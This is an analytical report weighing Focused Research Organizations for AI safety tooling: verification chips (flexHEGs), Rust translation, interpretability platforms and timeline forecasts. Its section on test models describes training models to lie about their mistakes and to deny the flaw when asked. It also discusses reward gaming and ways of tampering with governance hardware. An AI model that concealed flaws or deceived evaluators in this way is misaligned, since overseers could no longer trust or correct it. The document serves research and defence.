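#### What funders have offered

The idea had attracted philanthropic interest before the IFP plan. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) invited proposals for a round of $1–4 million and asked for prototypes within 12 months. The fund wanted components at a slightly more advanced stage than the prototype Ammann and Dalrymple later proposed to build in three years. Their plan covers the whole system, which explains part of the difference, but the fund's 12-month timetable also looks optimistic.

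Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* came closest to starting an FRO. In 2025 Longview, which advises donors, considered a seed grant of $2–10 million for an FRO that would produce working flexHEGs in two to three years. It had no team in mind and sought founders with industry experience in chip design and security. Even $10 million would pay for only about 14 people for two years, so the FRO would have needed more donors. The call closed in June 2025, and Longview's page lists no recipient.

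Longview also invited proposals for simpler devices, such as one that proves where a chip is. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away. A cheater can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. To make it seem nearer, the cheater would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device close to the server. An early prototype existed when Longview wrote the call.

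#### Could a determined owner break it?

The main doubt about flexHEGs is that a chip's owner may have the strongest reason to tamper with it. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) set the goal of resisting tampering even by governments. But Longview Philanthropy thought that a rival state that did not mind being caught could probably defeat the protection, and that the protection would work best at deterring owners who wanted to cheat in secret.

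The Survival and Flourishing Fund argued in 2024 that a chip's protections only need to make attacks too expensive to repeat on tens of thousands of chips. Suppose that an attack costs $10,000 per chip and ruins half of the chips, which cost $30,000 each. To get 10,000 unlocked chips, a government would have to attack 20,000, spending $200 million on the attacks and losing $300 million in ruined chips. A rich government could pay this but would have trouble hiding the work. The argument fails if attackers find a software bug that unlocks every chip at once.

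The update system is another risk. Ammann and Dalrymple want the rules to be changeable after a chip is sold, since nobody knows which rules governments will need. Whoever controls the updates could also disable other people's chips. In response, the Survival and Flourishing Fund proposed requiring several parties to approve each change, but there would still have to be agreement on who those parties are.

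#### What others have built since

By August 2026, evaluators had achieved one of the plan's aims with existing hardware. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). After both sides approved the code, the encrypted model and AVERI's encrypted questions went into a secure enclave, a protected area of Google's computers. Google did not see the questions, and AVERI did not see the model's weights. This is good evidence that private testing is practical when the company and the evaluator both accept Google's hardware, but two rival governments would probably want stronger guarantees.

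Companies are also working on a common format for this sort of evidence. In the same month, TII (2026), a research institute in Abu Dhabi, announced that it had joined AMD, Intel and OPAQUE in founding TRACE, an open standard for hardware-backed records of what a computer ran and under which rules. This partly contradicts the claim that industry would not act. But TRACE covers only records, and Ammann and Dalrymple also want hardware that can stop a forbidden computation.

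Other researchers hope to avoid redesigning the chips. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* outlines a system that rival states could add to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every data cable into or out of a data centre to record a fingerprint of everything passing through. An inspector could later choose a fingerprint and ask for the matching data, which would go to a secure facility for checking. The researchers expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. If this works, it could cover chips already in use, which flexHEGs would not.

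The field now has enough people to staff an FRO. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on verifying AI development in May 2026, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). One of the five teams in ARIA's residency also worked on hardware for governing AI, but it was not one of the two that launched in April. The team does not appear to have published a design, so its connection to flexHEG is unclear.

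### The Great Refactor

*The Great Refactor*, by Bradley and Sastry in the same IFP collection, proposes an FRO that would use AI to rewrite 100 million lines of open-source code by 2030. The code is in C and C++, older languages that require programmers to manage the computer's memory themselves. Mistakes in managing memory cause about 70% of the security flaws in such code.

A famous example is Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 in OpenSSL, an encryption library that had five core developers at the time. A visitor could send a server a short message, claim it was much longer, and ask for it back. The server would return the message along with whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords or secret keys. The flaw affected at least half a million servers and cost an estimated $500 million or more to clean up.

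Rust, a newer language, prevents most errors of this kind. Its compiler rejects many unsafe programs, and a running program stops if it tries to read past the end of a list. Bradley and Sastry's FRO would translate code into Rust in four steps:

1. Choose libraries that many programs depend on, that have few maintainers and that already have good tests.
2. Use AI to translate each library and improve its structure.
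3. Check that the old and new versions behave the same way by running tests and comparing their responses to large numbers of unusual inputs. Specialists would then review the result.
4. Help maintainers, large users and distributors of the Linux operating system to switch.

The budget is about $98 million over five years. Staff would cost $70 million, grants to maintainers $10 million and AI services $5 million. The 43 staff would include 15 Rust engineers to check translations and five security engineers. If these 20 people split the 100 million lines equally over the five years, each would have to review a million lines a year, or about 4,000 every working day. Nobody can read code carefully at that speed, so automated checks would have to find nearly all the mistakes.

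Those checks are weaker than the ones Lean makes. Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes an exact statement, but the Rust compiler doesn't check whether a new library does the same job as the old one. Tests cover only the cases that someone thought of or a computer generated. Other programs may also depend on an old library's undocumented quirks.

#### Is it worth $100 million?

Bradley and Sastry estimate that the project would save $2 billion. They assume that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that each exploited vulnerability costs $4.8 million on average, and that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000. Preventing one vulnerability would therefore save 0.005 × $4.8 million + $3,000 = $27,000, and saving $2 billion would require preventing about 74,000 memory errors. Since memory errors are 70% of all vulnerabilities, the estimate implies that the code contains about one vulnerability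 per 1,000 lines.

If attackers exploited only 0.1% of vulnerabilities, the savings would drop to about $580 million, still almost six times the cost. The case therefore depends less on the exact rate than on how many users install the new versions. Bradley and Sastry admit that important systems often run outdated software, and that maintainers who don't know Rust may be reluctant to take over code they cannot easily edit. They also expect attackers to move on to other methods, such as tricking employees.

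#### Why an FRO, and what has happened

Each company has a reason to secure its own code, but none is responsible for a free library that thousands of them use. Bradley and Sastry considered another DARPA project, a new government team and a federally funded research centre. They chose an FRO because its independence would help it hire good engineers, and it could combine public and private money and change its methods as AI improved. They suggest that government pay $50–75 million and that companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon cover 30–40% of the total.

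The plan's backers had not yet raised the $100 million when IEEE Spectrum covered it in early 2026, according to daily.dev's *AI Code Transforms C to Rust for Safer Software*. The article put the limit of reliable translation at about 5,000 lines, with human oversight. That figure is probably out of date, because later that year AI systems wrote Lean proofs millions of lines long.

Other groups are already building translation tools. DARPA's TRACTOR programme funds research on turning C into Rust, and Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes an open-source tool that translates code with language models but does not let them choose the overall strategy. This only partly weakens the proposal, because Bradley and Sastry planned to use other people's tools. Their FRO would mostly choose libraries, check the new code and persuade people to adopt it, and better AI does not remove the need for persuasion.

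### Mathematics for safe AI

ARIA's open call for FROs invited ideas in mathematics for safe AI, one of the broad subjects ARIA funds. Convergent Research told applicants to plan on £10–14 million over three to five years. Applicants also had to explain why ARIA's existing programmes would not produce the same result, or why the work needed a new organization. Neither of the two FROs that came out of the call works on mathematics for safe AI.

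The central idea is to have AI systems supply proofs along with their work. In an invented example, an AI writes software for a gas tank that may burst at a pressure above 100 units. The software adds gas only when the pressure gauge shows 90 or less, and each addition raises the pressure by at most 5 units. If the gauge is wrong by at most 3 units, the true pressure is at most 93 before the gas goes in and 98 afterwards. An operator can trust this result without trusting the AI that wrote the software.

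The main doubt is whether the mathematical model matches the world. If the gauge can be wrong by 6 units, the pressure could reach 101 even if the proof is correct. Engineers can measure a gauge's error, but writing down everything that an AI system must not do to a company or a person is much harder.

ARIA has supported this work mainly through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Ammann now directs, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. In June 2025, ARIA's *Phase 1* (2025) offered £18 million to one founding team for a new organization, similar to an FRO, that would fit advanced AI into the programme's system of proofs. The organization would have had its own staff and strict security, but would have pursued a research agenda instead of building a single tool.

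ARIA's *Empowering scientists to reach for the edge of the possible* lists an account by Dalrymple, published five months later, of a "pivot" in the programme. It is unclear whether ARIA awarded the £18 million. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* now focuses on using AI to speed up mathematical modelling and formal verification (proving that software or hardware meets its specification). A £20 million call in ARIA's *Funding opportunities* will fund tests of these methods in cybersecurity. A team that wants to build such tools can therefore apply for a grant without founding an FRO.

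### Interpretability tools

An FRO for interpretability could build software for studying a model's internal activity, collect open datasets of that activity, or make test models whose workings are already known. For example, an engineer might build a small network that adds two numbers in a particular way. If an interpretability tool showed the network adding them in a different way, researchers would know the tool was wrong.

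None of the ten American FROs that Convergent Research listed in April 2026 builds AI alignment or security tools. The Gap Map includes tools that use AI to explain other AI systems, but its entries only describe what is missing, without the milestones and budget of an FRO proposal.

The closest comparable proposal with a worked-out case for an FRO is about real neurons. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Focused Research Organization to Measure Complete Neuronal Input-Output Functions* proposes tools and open data to measure how a neuron's output depends on the signals it receives. The memo gives the usual reasons for preferring an FRO to a university or a startup.

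Biological neurons are difficult to measure because each added input multiplies the number of combinations to test. A neuron with only 20 inputs, each either on or off, would have 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. Researchers with access to an AI model's weights can calculate exactly how each artificial neuron responds, but they lack an explanation of what billions of these responses mean together. An interpretability FRO could copy the memo's plan for shared tools and data, but it would need different milestones.

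### Maps of the brain's social instincts

The case for brain mapping as alignment research starts with how people acquire values. Children learn much of what they know from experience, but inborn circuits help determine which experiences feel good or bad. Some of these circuits respond to food or pain, while others seem to make people care about praise, embarrassment or someone else's suffering.

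AI developers face a related problem when they choose what to reward during training. A model may learn to get a high score without doing what its developers wanted. If scientists knew how the brain connects a complicated social situation to a simple reward, they might design training signals that are harder to game. A wiring map could show which neurons feed into the reward circuits, and E11's method also marks some of the proteins at the connections between neurons.

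The biggest doubt is whether a map would reveal how the circuits work. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but they still cannot use it to predict all of the worm's behaviour. They would also need to know how each neuron responds to its inputs, which the Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes to measure.

Speed is another problem. E11 is behind on its plan to map a whole mouse brain by the end of 2029, and a human brain has more than 1,000 times as many neurons. Researchers could start with only the reward circuits, which are a small part of the brain, but a mouse's social instincts may differ from a person's in the ways that matter. Human instincts are also an imperfect model for AI, since they include jealousy and hostility to outsiders as well as kindness.

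These objections make it hard to justify a brain-mapping project mainly as AI safety work. They do not count against E11 itself, because cheaper brain maps would be valuable to neuroscientists even if they never helped with alignment.

### Computer models of the mind

CHI-FRO started in 2023 and aims to build standard models of human thinking that a computer can run, according to Convergent Research's *CHI-FRO*. Convergent set it up, and the Probabilistic Computing Foundation now hosts it. Its main tool is Gen, an open-source system for writing programs that reason about uncertainty, which it develops with an MIT research programme on intelligence.

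A program of this kind describes how hidden causes produce observations, then uses the observations to infer the causes. Suppose a household robot starts with a 50% probability that its owner wants tea and a 50% probability that they want coffee. Owners who want tea open the left cupboard 80% of the time, and those who want coffee open it 20% of the time. If the owner opens the left cupboard, the probability of tea rises to 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%. The robot could start making tea, or ask first if a mistake would be serious.

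An AI system that tracked its uncertainty about people's wishes in this way might be less likely to confidently pursue the wrong goal. CHI-FRO hopes its models will lead to AI that is "more human-like and better for humans", but it also wants to use them in mental health, education and economics.

It is unclear whether the approach would help with today's leading AI systems. These are large neural networks, and their assumptions about a user aren't written as a program that people can inspect. Developers would have to connect CHI-FRO's models to these networks or build a different kind of AI. A good model of human thinking could also make an AI better at manipulating people, because a calculation that predicts what someone wants can also predict what will persuade them.

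## Whether alignment and interpretability tools suit the model

The AI safety tools proposed for FROs have no results yet. Convergent wrote its selection tests for projects at this stage, and four questions drawn from them separate the main candidates fairly well.

| | Interpretability platform | Test models with hidden flaws | Verification hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a public good? | The code is, but computing time is not | Yes, until the answers leak | The designs are, but the devices are not |
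| Does it have an end point? | Hardly, because AI models keep changing | Yes | Yes, for a prototype |
| Does it need a coordinated team? | Yes, for the largest models | A small one | Yes |
| Does someone already supply it? | Mostly | In small sets | In part |

### A shared interpretability platform

An AI model reads text in fragments called tokens. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers. Interpretability researchers record these lists, change some of the numbers and see how the answer changes. If a researcher suspects that a pattern in these numbers represents "the user is a child", she can remove it and see whether the model stops simplifying its language.

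Recording the numbers a model's layers produce is easy on a small model and hard on a large one. Suppose a model has 100 layers that each produce 10,000 numbers per token, with each number stored in two bytes. Recording one token takes 2 megabytes, and recording a million tokens, the length of several novels, takes 2 terabytes. A large model also runs on many chips, so the software has to collect numbers from all of them without slowing the model down too much.

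Even so, much of the platform exists. Free libraries such as TransformerLens and nnsight do this work on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. NSF has also funded the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which runs such experiments for researchers who lack the chips. So a university has already taken on the kind of project that FRO advocates usually say universities leave unbuilt.

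An FRO could take a narrower job, such as promising to support every major open-weight model within a month of its release, at no more than twice the cost of running the model normally. Outsiders could check whether it kept that promise, but the service would have to continue, so somebody would have to take it over when the FRO's term ended. Lean has an upkeep problem too, but its developers decide when it changes, whereas an interpretability team has to keep up with whatever AI companies do to their models.

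### Test models with hidden flaws

Nobody knows for certain what an ordinary AI model is hiding, if anything, so it is hard to tell whether a tool for finding hidden flaws works. Test models solve this by supplying the answer in advance:

1. Engineers take an open-weight model and train it further until it has one flaw, such as lying about its own mistakes.
2. They train it to deny the flaw when someone asks.
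3. They check that the flaw appears when it should, and record it in an answer key.
4. Other researchers get the model without the key, and the engineers score how often each tool finds the flaw.

Some of the models should have no flaw, to catch tools that raise an alarm every time.

Researchers have already made sets like this. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists a 2025 paper from Anthropic that tried lie-detection methods on a suite of dishonest models, and another that used deliberately "quirky" models.

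A larger shared set of models would still be useful. Suppose one tool finds the flaw in 60% of models and another in 40%. With 20 models, the score is 12 to 8, and two equally good tools would differ by at least that much slightly more than a quarter of the time. With 100 models, the score is 60 to 40, and equally good tools would differ by that much only about once in 200 comparisons.

The set has a clear end point and is free to copy, but it becomes less useful as a test once the answer key leaks, because developers can then tune their tools to the known flaws. The team would have to hold back some models and release them over several years.

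It is scientifically uncertain whether planted flaws resemble natural ones. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a Google DeepMind paper also on Arb Research's list, argues that the field lacked examples that anyone could confidently label as deceptive or honest. Planting the same flaw by several methods would help, because a tool that caught only one version would probably be detecting the method rather than the flaw.

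The work may be too small for an FRO. At a typical FRO's rate of $350,000 per person per year, eight people working for 18 months would cost about $4 million. That is a fifth of Convergent's usual minimum. An existing nonprofit could do the work with a grant.

### Verification hardware

The project that best fits the tests is a chip that can prove how its owner uses it. Chip designers, cryptographers and specialists in tamper-proof enclosures would have to build one device together, and a flaw in any part could compromise the rest. The team could publish its designs and finish with a prototype that hired attackers with an agreed budget fail to break into. Google's secure enclaves and the TRACE standard already provide part of what the designers want.

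Demand is the weak point, because the users would include AI companies and governments that may not want anyone checking on them. A working prototype could sit unused until a law or treaty required its use.

### Who supplies these tools now

AI companies have the models, the chips and a direct interest in knowing what their products are doing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have interpretability teams, according to Arb Research. Anthropic has released software for circuit tracing, which maps the internal steps that lead a model to an answer, and Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to probe another model for bad behaviour. But a company has little reason to make its tools work with rivals' models or to spend years answering outside users' questions. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of the five large AI companies it compared.

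Some suppliers are independent of the companies. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and services, and Transluce, a nonprofit, builds open tools for studying AI systems. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that both would examine its work from inside the company, along with Apollo Research and METR, which evaluate AI models. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

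Apollo began as a nonprofit project and announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a legally stated social mission. Apollo Research (2026) expected demand for its research and safety tests to grow and to be hard to meet as a nonprofit, and it was setting up a team to sell software for monitoring AI agents. In the earlier model's terms, a company can capture a growing share of a tool's worth, at least for monitoring, so Convergent would send such a project to investors.

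Philanthropic money has become easier to find too. In 2024, Coefficient Giving, a large US funder, committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training new people for the field. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It approved one $10 million grant, to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute, 12 days after the first conversation. It now also recruits founders through *Project Tailwind*, which calls for people to start organizations that will work on basic problems "that no one owns".

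Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. An AI safety FRO may therefore benefit more from Convergent's help with planning and management than from its help with fundraising.

### Resolution and the case for many bets

Resolution, the largest new alignment nonprofit, has almost the opposite structure to an FRO. Launched under the name Sequent, it brings together researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads it. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, with a few research directors who each choose what to work on and hire their own people.

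Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The $160 million equals 40% of all the funding Convergent has secured since 2021. Of that amount, $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs. An FRO's later funding would normally depend on whether its tool worked, but a group exploring many ideas has no single result to test.

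Resolution says it chose its form because it wants to try many approaches to alignment and does not think any one is likely to succeed. A team with a single goal could not give this reason. If, hypothetically, each of eight approaches had a 10% chance of working, trying all eight instead of one would raise the chance of at least one success from 10% to 57% (1 − 0.9⁸). The gain would be smaller if the approaches tended to fail for the same reason.

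Resolution also expects the approaches to help one another. For example, debate, in which two AI systems argue and a judge rewards the more convincing one, might be safe if training reached its ideal end point. Researchers who study how networks learn could find out whether ordinary training ever reaches that point. If separate organizations shared results only every six months, there would be few such exchanges before superintelligence, which Resolution thinks may be only a few years away.

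Convergent would probably turn this plan down as too broad for an FRO. Both positions make sense, because Resolution is looking for an approach that works, while an FRO needs founders who can already describe what they will build.

Resolution could also work with an FRO as a customer, because its grant includes a small budget for outside research and for shared infrastructure it depends on. It could equally become a competitor, because it is hiring engineers and hopes to share its automation software with similar groups.

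Resolution considered joining an AI company but stayed independent, partly so that it could speak out if it found that alignment was not working, and partly because it thinks safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches. The first reason also applies to an FRO that builds test models, because an AI company would be using them to grade its own products.

### Access, computing and pay

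Outside researchers have the least access to the most important models. In October 2026, METR got deep access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). An FRO that studied the internals of an unreleased model would probably face similar limits.

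An FRO could build its platform on open-weight models, publish the code, and let a company's staff run it on the company's private models, so the FRO would never need the private weights. Outsiders would then have to trust the company's account of the results, unless the test ran on hardware that could prove what was run.

One reason Resolution gives for being large is that AI companies may refuse to share their best models with groups that lack strong security. Suppose good security costs $2 million a year for an organization of any size. That would add 29% to the $7 million annual budget of a 20-person FRO, but 7% to the budget of an 80-person organization that spends the same amount per person. An FRO could avoid most of this cost by borrowing a secure site from a larger group.

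Computing would be expensive mainly if the team paid for outside researchers to use its tools. If 500 researchers each ran $10,000 worth of experiments a year on a free platform, they would cost $5 million, most of the budget of that 20-person team. The team could avoid this cost by giving away the code and charging for computing, but that would disadvantage academics with small grants. Building the tools takes much less computing, because researchers can study a finished model without training a new one. Resolution, which has far more money than an FRO, plans small and medium experiments and no large training runs. Coefficient Giving also encourages its grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets.

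It also encourages them to raise salaries. Resolution pays well above nonprofit norms but cannot match the shares that AI companies offer, and it admits that it may worsen a shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting the same people as everyone else. An FRO can recruit more widely because it mostly needs engineers who can run software on thousands of chips or design a secure circuit, with no background in alignment required. AI companies also want these engineers, so pay would probably be a bigger problem than it has been for Convergent's biology FROs.

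### Tools that age and tools that help everyone

In 2023 many researchers would have supported an FRO to build sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks meant to break a model's activity into patterns people can name. According to Arb Research, by 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reported poor results on practical tasks and given this research a lower priority. The FRO would have been two years into a five-year plan to build a tool that one of its most important users no longer wanted much.

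Adaptable goals help with this, as they helped Lean FRO. Building the parts that many methods share also helps. Software for recording and changing a model's activity stays useful when researchers switch methods of analysis, while a large collection of finished sparse autoencoders is tied to both the method and the models it came from. Test models should stay useful longer than either, since new tools can be tested on the same hidden flaws as old ones. However, flaws in a 2027 model may reveal little about a 2030 model with a different design.

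Another problem with open tools is that AI developers can use them to make their systems more capable. An engineer who can see why a model fails at arithmetic may be able to improve its performance. Instructions for planting a flaw that nobody can find would also help someone sabotage a model.

The large AI companies would gain least from open release because they have their own interpretability teams. Smaller developers and the outside researchers the tool is meant for would gain more. Resolution's approach is to publish openly by default after checking for dangerous uses. An FRO could do the same, for example by releasing the test models but sharing the methods for hiding flaws only with researchers it has vetted. Each such restriction makes the tool less of a public good, so an FRO would need to agree on the rules with its donors before it started. Verification hardware poses less of this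 problem because it is meant to check or limit what developers do.

### How long would a new tool matter?

If a tool takes *b* years to build and matters until *T* years after the project starts, its useful life is *T* − *b* years, or zero if *T* is less than *b*.

Forecasts of *T* have become much shorter. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

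A strict test is to assume that a tool stops mattering on the day such AI arrives, because the AI could quickly build a replacement. The table compares two projects that start on 1 January 2027, one ready in July 2028 and the other in January 2032.

| Tool matters until | Where the date comes from | Useful life, 18-month project | Useful life, five-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Lifland and colleagues, extending the recent trend in AI research skill | None | None |
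| July 2028 | Lifland and colleagues, extending what staff report about AI's help | None | None |
| End of 2028 | Even odds in August 2026, from the group's boldest forecaster | 6 months | None |
| End of 2031 | A slower case, chosen for illustration | 3.5 years | None |
| End of 2035 | The latest date from AI company leaders that Arb Research recorded in 2025 | 7.5 years | 4 years |

Neither project finishes in time in the two fastest cases, so those cases affect whether to start a project but not which one to choose. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. If the chance is 65% and the other 35% is divided equally between the last two rows, the expected useful life is about 1.9 years for the shorter project and 0.7 years for the longer one. If such AI were certain not to arrive before 2028, the figures would be 5.5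 and 2 years. The shorter project has the same proportional advantage in both calculations, but a donor who believes the 65% figure would need either tool to be almost three times as valuable per year of use to justify its cost.

A slower project can make up for lost time by producing a better tool. In the last row, the five-year tool would need to be about 1.9 times as useful per year as the 18-month one. In the row above, no improvement would be enough. A five-year team could also release a rough version after 18 months, which fits Rodriques's advice to publish early.

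If changes in AI models make each tool obsolete after two years, the useful life in the last row becomes two years for both, and finishing early gains nothing unless someone updates the tool. A short project followed by paid maintenance would then do better than either project in the table.

These forecasts change too quickly to support precise plans. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's date for a lesser milestone, the full automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Seven months later, METR's estimate implied a pace of progress that had less than a 4% chance under even the boldest forecaster's model.

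The strict assumption about *T* may also be wrong. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but thinks a shortage of computing power could slow what happens next. People might then work alongside very capable AI researchers for years, and would need trustworthy tools to check the AIs' work.

For verification hardware, *T* depends partly on politics. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A pause would delay the day the hardware stopped mattering, and the parties to an agreement would need a way to check that the others were complying. The three-year project that Ammann and Dalrymple proposed is therefore too slow for the fastest forecasts, but it could be ready in time if the world chose to slow AI development.

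### Would AI agents make the team unnecessary?

AI may shorten *b* as well as *T*. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the longest time horizon of a public model at up to 27 hours, on tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 it was about one hour. They estimate that it doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach about 170 hours, a full working month, in September 2027.

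The trend seems more reliable than the exact horizon lengths. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at the current rate that would move the September date by only about four months.

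AI may be much further behind on work inside companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections based on METR's benchmark with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The projected length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If AI is 33 times behind on real work but improving at the same rate, every date comes about 18 months later, the time needed for five doublings. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the delay could be longer.

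Faster engineering shortens only part of a project. In the invented figures below, AI agents make engineering four times as fast and leave everything else unchanged.

| Project | Engineering | Everything else | Total now | Total with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability platform | 12 months | 6 months: arranging access, working with users | 18 months | 9 months |
| Test models | 8 months | 10 months: choosing flaws, checking they are realistic | 18 months | 12 months |
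| Verification hardware | 12 months | 24 months: making chips, attacking them, persuading buyers | 36 months | 27 months |

If the platform is needed until the end of 2028, its useful life rises from six to 15 months.

Agents are less helpful in choosing what to build. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a test resembles the hardest part of making test models, which is deciding what flaws a real AI system might have and how it would hide them. These results describe the models of late 2026, and METR's tasks with checkable answers became easy for AI very quickly.

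Cheaper engineering also weakens the argument for an FRO. The free tool in the earlier model cost $40 million and could earn $20 million from paid support. If AI agents cut the cost to $15 million, a startup could give the tool away and still cover its costs. Two professors with a small grant might also be able to build it without the team of engineers that universities find hard to hire. Lean FRO has already dropped plans for better error-finding tools because AI agents do that work well.

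However, a startup could not count on the $20 million. If agents make a tool cheap to build, a rival could also copy it cheaply and win the customers for paid support. Even with agents, someone would still have to maintain the platform, keep the answer key secret and negotiate with an AI company over access. And if AI systems write a tool for inspecting AI systems, people outside the company that made those systems have to check that the tool works, and test models would be a good way to do that.

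These jobs need a stable but small organization. Five people for 18 months would cost about $2.6 million at a typical FRO's rate, before computing costs. Coefficient Giving recently approved almost four times that amount in 12 days, so such a team might be funded before Convergent finished its technical review. Verification hardware is different because it still needs chips, laboratories and specialists who can try to break the chips.
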